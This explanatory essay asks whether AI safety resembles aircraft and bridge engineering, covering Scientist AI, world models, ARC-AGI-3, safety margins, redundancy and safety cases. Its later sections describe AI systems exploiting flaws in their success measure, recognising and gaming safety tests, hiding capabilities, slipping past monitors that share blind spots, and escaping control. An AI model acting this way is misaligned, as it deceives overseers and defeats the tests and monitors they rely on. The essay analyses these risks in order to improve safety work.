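By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mostly a plan. The 2026 paper sets out what rewriting the training data must achieve, but not a finished method for doing it. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* These products will first be used to check the actions of other companies' AI agents. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in backing from Canada and Germany.

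### What an agent has to know

Scientist AI depends on separating knowledge of the world from preferences about it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *General agents contain world models*, which proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a *world model*, meaning a way to predict what each action will lead to.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives a goal from outside and chooses actions to reach it. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be perfect. Its chance of reaching each goal has to be at least (1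 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof recovers the probabilities from choices between two options. Suppose Rosa has a watering robot with a sticky valve. She tells it to turn the valve ten times, but first to press a green button if the valve will open more than six times, or a red one if six or fewer. If the valve opens on 70 per cent of turns, the robot should press green, because the chance of more than six openings is about 65 per cent. If she changes the dividing line to seven, it should press red, because the chance of more than seven is only about 38 per cent. Rosa can infer from a competent robot's switch from green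 to red that the valve opens about 70 per cent of the time.

The bound on the error gets tighter as goals get longer. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.1). The error is then at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and about 0.01 if it can handle 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would have to know the probability to within about 0.03 if it could handle 5,001 subgoals. But the theorem doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues construct one that chooses perfectly whatever the probabilities are, so nobody could learn the probabilities from its choices.

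They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem requires the agent to see everything relevant, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their situation.

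None of this shows that a capable system has motives of its own. The agent in the theorem works towards whatever goal it is given, and the theorem doesn't cover what it would do without one. Nor does a world model determine a goal, since a saboteur and a gardener could have the same model of a greenhouse. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof shows that an agent that succeeds at goals must have knowledge of the world, but not that a system with that knowledge must have goals, so Scientist AI could exist even if the theorem holds everywhere.

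But the theorem suggests that a good predictor is close to being an agent. An accurate world model contains what a planner needs for any well-defined objective, so someone with the model only needs to add a search for good actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then taking that action.

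### The pressure to build agents

People have good reasons to let an AI act instead of only advising them. Gwern gives two in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that AIs that only advise will lose out to ones that act. The first is economic. If a greenhouse owner has to approve every turn of a valve, the system can respond only when she is awake and paying attention, and avoiding that work was much of what she wanted to pay for. The second is that acting makes a system more intelligent. Learning well involves choosing which data to examine, which calculation to try next and when to stop, and a system can learn to make those choices better by seeing how they turn out.

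*Tools want to become agents* adds that even an advisory system might recommend being made an agent. If Rosa asks it for the best plan for running her greenhouse within her budget, it will consider everything she owns, including the system itself, which is one of her most useful possessions. The best plan may well be to let it control the valves. It could recommend this without any wish for power, because that would be the correct answer to her question.

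OpenAI's products fit the economic argument. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of its best model at the time, credits research on reinforcement learning as well as prediction, and advertises that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. Two months later, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the next version for professional work, coding and using a computer. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies in general make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

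The marketing of AI agents is evidence of what customers want, but only weak evidence that agents are more intelligent. Most of a model's knowledge may come from its first stage of training, when it only predicts text. Later training to act may mostly teach it to use that knowledge.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a better test of Gwern's second reason. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, model how the game works, find out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Players score higher when they take fewer actions compared with people, so trying everything at random does badly.

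People solved every environment in the Foundation's tests, while frontier models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 led ARC Prize's table with 30.16 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in November, also on an adapted setup.

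On the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same change raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent (the model was GPT-5.6 Sol). The standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapted one is closer to how people use them. Even on the standard setup, more than half of the March gap had closed by September.

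ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. When testers let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, added the rules of combat, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what it saw. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a player this competent must have learned a world model, and in this case the model can be read in Astra's notes.

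These results show that AI systems can discover a goal without being told what it is, which is more than following an instruction. But the designers of each game chose what counts as winning, and working out the rules of an unfamiliar board game doesn't give a person a new ambition. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests means-end reasoning and the ability to discover a goal, not whether a system has goals that outlast the game. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are predictable and have definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

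The scores give some support to Gwern's second reason, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build Astra and base models still struggle with the much simpler ARC-AGI-1. But a fair comparison would need a predictor that reasons at length, is built with similar resources and isn't trained on outcomes, and LawZero has not yet shown one.

### How far a predictor would go

The best reply to the argument about pressure is that much valuable work produces an answer. Doctors want diagnoses, engineers want to know whether a design will fail, and mathematicians want proofs. A predictor could help with all of these and leave people to decide what to do. It could even help choose experiments, which Bengio and colleagues think is possible without a reinforcement learning agent. Suppose the leaves of Rosa's tomatoes turn yellow, and the cause is equally likely to be a virus or a lack of magnesium.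 One test is positive 90 per cent of the time with the virus and 10 per cent without it. Another is positive 60 per cent of the time with the virus and 50 per cent without it. Rosa can use these predictions to choose the first test, because its result will better distinguish the two causes.

Some tasks require action as well as answers. Running a greenhouse overnight or working in a web browser for hours takes more decisions than a person could comfortably approve one by one. In other tasks, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, the player can learn what they need to know only by acting. A predictor can identify the most informative action, but a person or a system then has to take it, observe the result and query the predictor again.

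Long plans are a problem even when there is plenty of time. If Rosa chooses one of ten actions each day, there are 10^30 possible plans for a 30-day month. A predictor might estimate the crop from any one of them, but she couldn't ask about them all, so something has to search for the promising ones. Bengio and colleagues would put this kind of search in ordinary program code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check each proposed action for harm. A machine that does the search and carries out the plan is an agent, even if every estimate it uses comes from a system without goals.

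## How do engineers make aircraft and bridges safe?

The second claim is that means-end reasoning makes AI safety a different kind of problem from the safety of aircraft or bridges. To judge it, we need to know how engineers make those safe. Roughly, they decide what a structure or machine is for and where people will use it, predict how it will behave, leave a margin for error, add backups and test their predictions. Then they explain in writing why these steps are enough.

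### Purpose, surroundings and hazards

Suppose Rosa the gardener wants a footbridge over a stream. Before choosing timber, an engineer would ask what will cross the bridge, since a bridge for one person with a wheelbarrow can be much lighter than one for a crowd. The engineer would also ask how high the stream floods and how much snow settles in winter.

For flight-control systems such as autopilots, this work is much more formal. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, break it into eight steps:

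1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold the aircraft's altitude within a certain range.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Write safety requirements, including how rarely each kind of failure may happen.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
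6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Put together the argument that the system is safe.

Engineers usually repeat the early steps several times, because a fix can introduce new hazards. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they also have to consider what happens when that system fails.

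Engineers cannot consider every possible storm or flood, so they usually choose the worst events that the design must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami for a nuclear power station. The design should then survive milder events too.

Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety depends on a machine's surroundings as well as on the machine itself. A program that is harmless in one aircraft could be deadly in another, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but doesn't certify software separately.

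### Margins and models

A structure's *limit load* is the greatest load engineers expect it to meet in service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) normally requires designers of large aircraft to multiply this by 1.5 to get the *ultimate load*, which the structure must bear for at least three seconds without failing. If the heaviest load Rosa expected on her footbridge were 2 tonnes, the same factor would require it to hold 3 tonnes. Bridge engineers also use safety factors, though their codes often apply separate ones to the loads and to the strength of the materials.

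The margin allows for a weak batch of metal, a stronger gust than expected or a small mistake in the calculations. It won't make up for calculations that are wrong by a factor of three, so engineers also need to know how far to trust their predictions. For an aircraft wing, the predictions come from a *finite element model*, a computer model that divides the structure into many small pieces and calculates how each one pushes and pulls on its neighbours.

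Airbus tested such a model by loading a full-size A380 airframe until the wings failed. FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target* puts the failure between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, slightly short of the target. The aviation news service AIN (2006) reports that the model's estimate of the failure point was accurate to within 3 per cent. Airbus therefore had good reason to trust the model when refining the design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure.

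A large safety margin does little good if the engineers' model leaves out what causes the failure. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had allowed for the steady pressure of strong winds. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting until it broke apart. London's Millennium Bridge had a milder problem in 2000. When the deck swayed slightly, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Its owners closed it after two days and later had dampers fitted. Making either bridge 50 per cent stronger against the loads its designers had in mind would not have prevented the problem.

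### One failure in a billion hours

An aircraft also has pumps, valves, sensors and computers, which can fail even when nothing overloads them. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a few people no more than about once in 10 million. For a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours. No single failure may be catastrophic on its own, however unlikely it is.

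The billion comes from some rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They also assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

10^−6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^−9

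The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft built to it have had an acceptable safety record. But it warns that a calculated 10^−9 isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

A manufacturer might try to show that a system meets this limit just by running it and waiting for failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10^−9 per hour, the manufacturer needs a failure-free test long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing.

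e^(−T × 10^−9) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10^−9 ≈ 3 × 10^9 hours

That is about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies day and night would cut it to 340 years, but a single failure would make the test longer still.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this case against relying on tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and found that testers should expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure. Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are rarer and take longer to find. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six repairs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued,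 the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about another 340,000 years.

Engineers establish such low failure rates by testing the parts and using their knowledge of the design to calculate the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and needs only one. By the same formula, showing that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. A manufacturer can do that with 100 pumps in about four months. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is at most 10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10. Engineers calculate this rate from the single-pump tests and the way the pumps are connected, without having observed it.

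The calculation is manageable only if the design is simple enough. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, therefore recommend designing life-critical systems so that a reliability model needs few interacting components and can describe their failures simply. The calculation is harder for complex software, which has too many possible states to test them all. For such systems the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them, and reviewing and testing the work against them. This process reduces mistakes but, unlike the pump test, doesn't measure a failure rate.

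### Backups that fail together

Aircraft designers rely heavily on redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a job. Suppose an aircraft has three control channels and can fly on any one of them. Each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is tiny:

10^−4 × 10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−12

Now suppose that 1 per cent of a channel's failures have a cause that disables the other two as well. The chance of losing all three becomes about

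0.01 × 10^−4 = 10^−6

This is a million times worse. A fourth channel would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too. To reach 10^−9, the designers would have to cut shared failures from one in 100 to one in 100,000.

In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the debris became such a shared cause when it disabled all three hydraulic systems. The FAA asks designers to look for anything that could disable several systems at once, including leaking fluid, a local fire, a shared sensor and a mistake that a mechanic might repeat on each system. If designers can't show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic. Designers can reduce the risk by placing backups far apart and giving them separate power supplies.

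Keeping copies of a program far apart doesn't protect against a mistake in its design, because every copy has the same mistake. Some engineers therefore have separate teams write different programs for the same job. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Using different versions probably still improves safety, but engineers can't calculate the chance that all of them fail at once by multiplying their failure rates together.

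A backup can also be broken without anybody noticing. In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a hidden failure about four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. By the time of the check, there is about a 4 in 1,000 chance that it has failed. If one more failure would be catastrophic, the FAA's limit is 1 in 1,000, which checking every 250 hours would meet. The FAA prefers a monitor that detects the failure at once.

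Another kind of protection is a *guard*, a simple component that monitors a complicated one and intervenes if the complicated one leaves a safe range. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, can use a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow without tracking everything in the core. Engineers can then focus most of their checking on the guard, which is much easier to understand.

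### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "assurance case", which also covers properties other than safety.

The main claim for Rosa's footbridge might be that it can safely carry 20 people. To support it, the engineer would argue that the beams can bear the ultimate load, that the foundations can survive the worst credible flood and that yearly inspections will catch rot before it makes the bridge unsafe. The evidence would be calculations, a load test and flood records. A sceptical reviewer might ask what happens if all 20 people jump up and down in unison. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an objection a *defeater*. The engineer has to answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to look for defeaters because anyone who has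 spent months building a case for safety tends to believe it.

A finished case should support separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. An engineer who is 95 per cent confident should expect to be wrong one time in 20, so a claimed failure rate of 10^−9 means little if the argument behind it is doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer arguments that rule a failure out. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is very improbable.

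They conclude from the accident record that engineers are now very good at building aircraft systems that meet their specifications. They blame modern failures on step 5, where engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, and on the steps before it. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An automatic function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The engineers had not dealt properly with the possibility of that fault.

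### What the method assumes

These methods work well when several assumptions hold, at least approximately:

- Engineers know what the system is for. Rosa can say what her footbridge must do and what would count as failure, whereas AI developers often can't state exactly what they want from a general-purpose system.
- They know the environment well enough to set limits on it. A wing has a greatest expected load, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI system that people use for almost anything.
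- Failures don't seek out weaknesses. A crack may start at a weak point, but it doesn't look for the place that the inspector skipped. The FAA's definition of external events leaves out sabotage for a similar reason, since an intelligent opponent is a problem for security engineers. An AI system that searches for means to an end might find the gaps in its own safeguards.
- The parts fail independently, or engineers can find the shared causes and limit them. Copies of one AI model are likely to have the same faults.
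- The system behaves in tests as it does in use. A wing bends in the same way under the same load whether it is in a test hall or in the air, but an AI model that can recognise a test might behave differently in one.

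## What changes when the engineered system searches for its own means?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks people who worry about catastrophic AI should adopt the safety practices of other engineers. In 2021 Achiam wrote on Twitter that rejecting those practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later Achiam called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error to accept.

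In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes quotes these remarks and explains why he disagrees. Byrnes, a physicist, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor that had to work inside the Sun's corona. He regards their methods as the bare minimum for a safe general AI but thinks nobody yet knows how to apply them to one.

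### A job without a specification

Byrnes's colleagues knew exactly what their devices had to do. A sensor might have to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with limits on noise and drift, as long as conditions stayed within a stated range. Byrnes asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI told to found a company and make about $250 billion, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have written a document telling Bezos what to do in every situation, because it would have had to explain how to run a modern cloud computing business, a kind of business that did not exist yet.

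More careful paperwork would not fix this, because the owner of such an AI would value it for finding profitable actions that nobody had foreseen. If she could list the right actions in advance, a much simpler program could carry them out.

Rosa the gardener doesn't know how to build a footbridge either, but she can describe the result she wants, and an engineer can inspect every beam before anybody crosses. She could also ask an AI that runs her tomato business for a yearly profit of £50,000. But the AI could reach that target by selling good tomatoes or by cheating her customers, and it would keep finding new ways to make money after an engineer had inspected it.

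Byrnes argues that it isn't enough for the specification to list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He says a clever AI that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys their spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. In both cases somebody has to make the AI obey, and nobody can do that to the standard his colleagues worked to.

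This is too dismissive of long documents. A manager who wants to treat staff fairly still learns from employment law, because fair-minded people disagree about notice periods. One commenter on the post points out that AI companies already write very long specifications for their chatbots, covering requests for medical advice or help with a bioweapon. These documents, the commenter adds, grow as the models become more capable. Another commenter finds current models fairly easy to align this way, but both expect more trouble from much more capable systems.

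Rosa could also hire a human manager without a full specification. She would rely on the law, the manager's references and ordinary decency, and she might keep the bank password to herself. Some AI systems, such as one that only keeps a greenhouse at 20 °C, can have a specification as exact as the sensor's. Byrnes's argument applies to AI that does open-ended work. He suspects that a useful specification for such an AI would describe its motives rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how anyone would write or test one.

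### Conditions nobody can reproduce in a test

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith describes two tasks for developers. They have to give an AI objectives that don't lead to dangerous power-seeking over some range of inputs, and then keep it from receiving inputs outside that range. The wider the range, the less they have to restrict the inputs. But an AI that runs a company changes its own surroundings by creating new products, customers and rivals, so its own actions may expose it to inputs outside the range its developers checked.

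In the comments on his post, Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, but 10 per cent of the time or never at high speed in cold rain. That car is reliable on the track but not robust. Byrnes accepts that developers could make a language model just as reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but he notes that nobody has yet made one that users cannot jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules).

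Engineers can sometimes make a device work the first time in a place they can't visit. Byrnes's colleagues couldn't test their component for the Parker Solar Probe in the Sun's corona, but they could expose it to heat and radiation on Earth. Engineers design tests like these to produce many measurements, not just a pass or fail, so they can check their models of the device, as Airbus did with the A380's wing.

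Carlsmith argues that AI developers lack the kind of understanding that aircraft designers have when they put a machine together part by part, using physical principles they know. AI developers choose an architecture, a scoring rule and a training process, and then have to investigate the system that comes out. Research may improve their understanding, but companies can train and sell larger models without waiting for it.

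Even knowing exactly how a very capable agent works might not be enough to predict what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers knew its code, but they generally couldn't tell which move it would play without running it. If they could have, they would have been as good at chess as Deep Blue.

Bridges and aircraft are an unusually demanding comparison, though. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They relied on experience with large numbers of patients, which is closer to how developers learn about AI models.

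Some people hope that AI will improve gradually enough for developers to learn from small failures. Byrnes compares this to testing increasingly powerful nuclear weapons when people fear that the full-sized one might ignite the atmosphere. Tests at a tenth and then a fifth of the planned yield would not make the full-sized test safe. His comparison fits if the danger appears suddenly at some level of capability. If weaker systems show milder forms of the same fault, gradual development is more like loading a bridge slowly and watching for bending. We can't settle which comparison is right by argument alone.

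### A million plans for one decision

The differences between AI and a bridge described so far also apply to drugs or employees. Search makes a larger difference, because a system that looks for the best way to reach a goal may also find flaws in the measure of its success.

Suppose Rosa asks an AI to plan her deliveries so that her accounting software records the lowest possible cost. The software has a bug that makes it record a cost of zero after a certain sequence of orders and refunds. One plan in a million contains that sequence, so Rosa would probably never trigger the bug if she chose plans at random.

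The AI examines N plans and takes the one with the lowest recorded cost. The chance that any one plan avoids the bug is 1 − 10^−6. If the plans are independent random draws, the chance that all of them avoid it is that number multiplied by itself N times. The AI therefore finds at least one exploit with probability

P = 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^N

It uses any exploit it finds, because an exploit has a cost of zero and every plan without one has a higher cost. The table shows the result for this bug and for one a thousand times rarer.

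| Plans examined | One exploit per million plans | One exploit per billion plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |

Making the bug a thousand times rarer greatly reduces the risk, unless the AI also examines more plans. If it examines a thousand times as many, the risk is unchanged.

The same formula applies to a fleet of aircraft. A fault that occurs on one flight in a million has a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in a million flights, but almost all of those flights land safely. Rosa's AI considers a million plans to make a single decision, so nearly two thirds of its decisions go wrong.

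The AI's search also makes random testing unreliable. If one plan in a million triggers the bug, a tester who picked plans at random might conclude that the software is safe enough. But an AI that examined a million plans before each decision would trigger the bug about 630,000 times as often as the tester expected.

Whether search is dangerous depends on what the measure rewards. The calculation assumes that exploits score higher than honest plans. If the bug recorded an enormous cost instead of zero, search would make Rosa safer, because an AI that compared just two plans would choose an exploit only if both were exploits, and the chance of that is one in a trillion.

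Real planners don't draw plans at random either. A program that works backwards from its goal, as the General Problem Solver did, might reach the bug in a few steps. Another might stay close to familiar delivery routes and never find it. N is therefore a rough stand-in for how effectively a system searches, and nobody could measure it directly in a real AI.

Backup monitors help less than backup systems in an aircraft if they are copies of the same model. Suppose three AI monitors check every plan, and each misses one exploit in a hundred. If their misses are independent, an exploit has about a one in a million chance of getting past all three. If they are copies with the same blind spots, the chance is about 1 per cent.

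These figures assume that the planning AI knows what the monitors will miss. If it doesn't, it will probably try an exploit that they catch, and Rosa will learn about the bug.

A commenter on Byrnes's post is more hopeful, and suggests that if 99.9 per cent of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, people might use them to restrain the rest, much as societies build reliable institutions from unreliable people. This could work if the AIs have different faults. But a thousand copies of one model may all misbehave when the same opportunity arises, so the aligned majority could disappear all at once.

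### When a test can be gamed

An aircraft does not try to look safer than it is, but Carlsmith argues that an AI with bad objectives might, if it understood its situation and expected to achieve more by passing a safety test than by failing it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a similar point and adds that a pass might itself result from deception.

A small example shows how much evidence this could remove. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. Safe models pass a test 99 per cent of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 10 per cent of the time. A model that passes then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. But if unsafe models can recognise the test and behave well during it, they may also pass 99 per cent of the time. A pass then leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

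A system can get around a test without understanding it. Carlsmith describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and deleted it if it outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then varied the test environment so that they could not easily detect it. The organisms evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. They found both workarounds through mutation and selection, without planning.

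Human engineers have also designed machines to cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI testers can likewise make their tests more like ordinary use, but they may have to keep doing so as models get better at detecting the differences.

Tests would be incomplete even if the system behaved honestly in them. Navaie observes that the range of inputs to a capable AI is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests could cover it. Navaie also warns against borrowing aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To make such a number meaningful for AI, researchers would need a clear definition of failure, records of how often failures happen and a system whose behaviour doesn't keep changing.

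### Failures that engineers could not learn from

Many early aircraft crashed, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on this kind of trial and error with very powerful AI. The damage from a collapsed bridge is limited and doesn't spread, whereas an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread and become harder to contain. An AI that copied itself and gathered resources would be more like the virus. Unlike a bridge, a building that stored a virus capable of killing almost everybody ought to be able to survive a nuclear attack.

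*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) argues that some safety measures could make an AI failure more harmful. It compares AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and is hurt more. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail badly at some point and keeps getting more powerful until it does, a safety measure that only postpones the failure makes it worse.

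They don't object to maintenance checklists for aircraft, because a checklist doesn't obviously make a later crash more destructive. But they say their argument would apply more strongly to transport if the industry were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of passengers. So on their account, AI differs from aircraft in how much damage a later failure could do.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety could improve faster than danger grows. Safety measures rely on fallible people and equipment, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same average rate, danger would sometimes get ahead of safety.

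In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) add that small risks accumulate over the thousands of years they consider. A one in a thousand chance of disaster each year becomes a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years. But the same calculation applies to a nuclear arsenal. The argument about the climber is also weaker if she can use the extra time to reach a ledge and stop, or if developers can use it to find a repair.

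### What other engineers already know

Achiam is right that people who work on AI safety can learn from other fields. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. The sample was small and Navaie coded it alone, but a manufacturer could not certify an airliner without outside checks like these. Byrnes accepts much of this criticism and directs it at the AI companies, which he thinks lack the culture and the time for rigorous engineering. He and Achiam disagree about whether existing methods would be enough if the companies used them.

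In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that much AI safety research can count as safety engineering. For example, researchers identify a hazard when they study how a system might exploit its reward, and they work on reliability when they make a model cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object only to defining the whole field this way, because that would leave out legal proposals and philosophical work on AI goals.

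#### Accidents as failures of control

The usual contrast between AI and engineering also relies on a rather old-fashioned view of engineering, that accidents happen because parts fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. London's Millennium Bridge swayed because of how the deck and the pedestrians affected each other, even though nothing had broken. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that on this approach safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around a machine, so engineers can't establish it by checking components one at a time.

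Leveson's method of analysis, STPA, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Suppose an AI controls the vents and heating in Rosa's greenhouse, and she wants no worker to suffer heatstroke. The hazard is a temperature above 40 °C while somebody is inside, so the constraint is that the temperature must never exceed 40 °C when the greenhouse is occupied.

Rosa then draws a diagram of everything that controls the greenhouse, including the AI and herself, showing the commands each can give and the information each receives. She asks how each command could be unsafe. The AI might close the vents on a hot day or open them too late, and Rosa might overrule it because of an old temperature reading. Finally, she works out what could cause each mistake and changes the system to prevent it.

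A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that this makes a complete specification unnecessary. Rosa has to foresee only the outcomes she can't accept and the conditions that lead to them, not everything the AI will do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to AI that might escape human control. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and independence.

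That constraint is hard to meet. A thermostat can keep a greenhouse safe partly because warm air can't learn where the thermometer is. An AI, however, may have a reason to hide its capabilities, which overseers have to know before they can match them. Overseers also have to think of the right hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that STPA can find hazards that less structured methods miss, but that no known method guarantees finding them all. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls it intractable to list every harm an AI could cause. It recommends looking at one ability or kind of access at a time and asking what would become possible if that ability were as strong as it could plausibly be.

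Leveson's approach still counts against the second claim in one way, because the controllers in her diagrams include pilots, mechanics and managers, who choose their own means and sometimes take shortcuts or hide mistakes. Engineers therefore have long experience with means-end reasoners inside a system. But a pilot's abilities don't multiply from one year to the next, and a pilot usually wants the aircraft to land safely.

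#### Computer security

Unlike a bridge designer, a security engineer needs a design that will withstand every attack an intelligent opponent can find. Carlsmith suggests that computer security may be the closest comparison to the problem of AI that games its tests. The search calculation applies to security too, since an attacker who can try a million passwords is more dangerous than one who can try ten.

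An AI should be easier to guard against than a burglar in some ways, because its developers can copy it, run it through the same situation a thousand times, look inside it and retrain it. It should be harder in other ways, because an AI opponent would already be inside the system, doing useful work with access that the owner gave it on purpose. Cutting off that access would protect the owner but also end the work.

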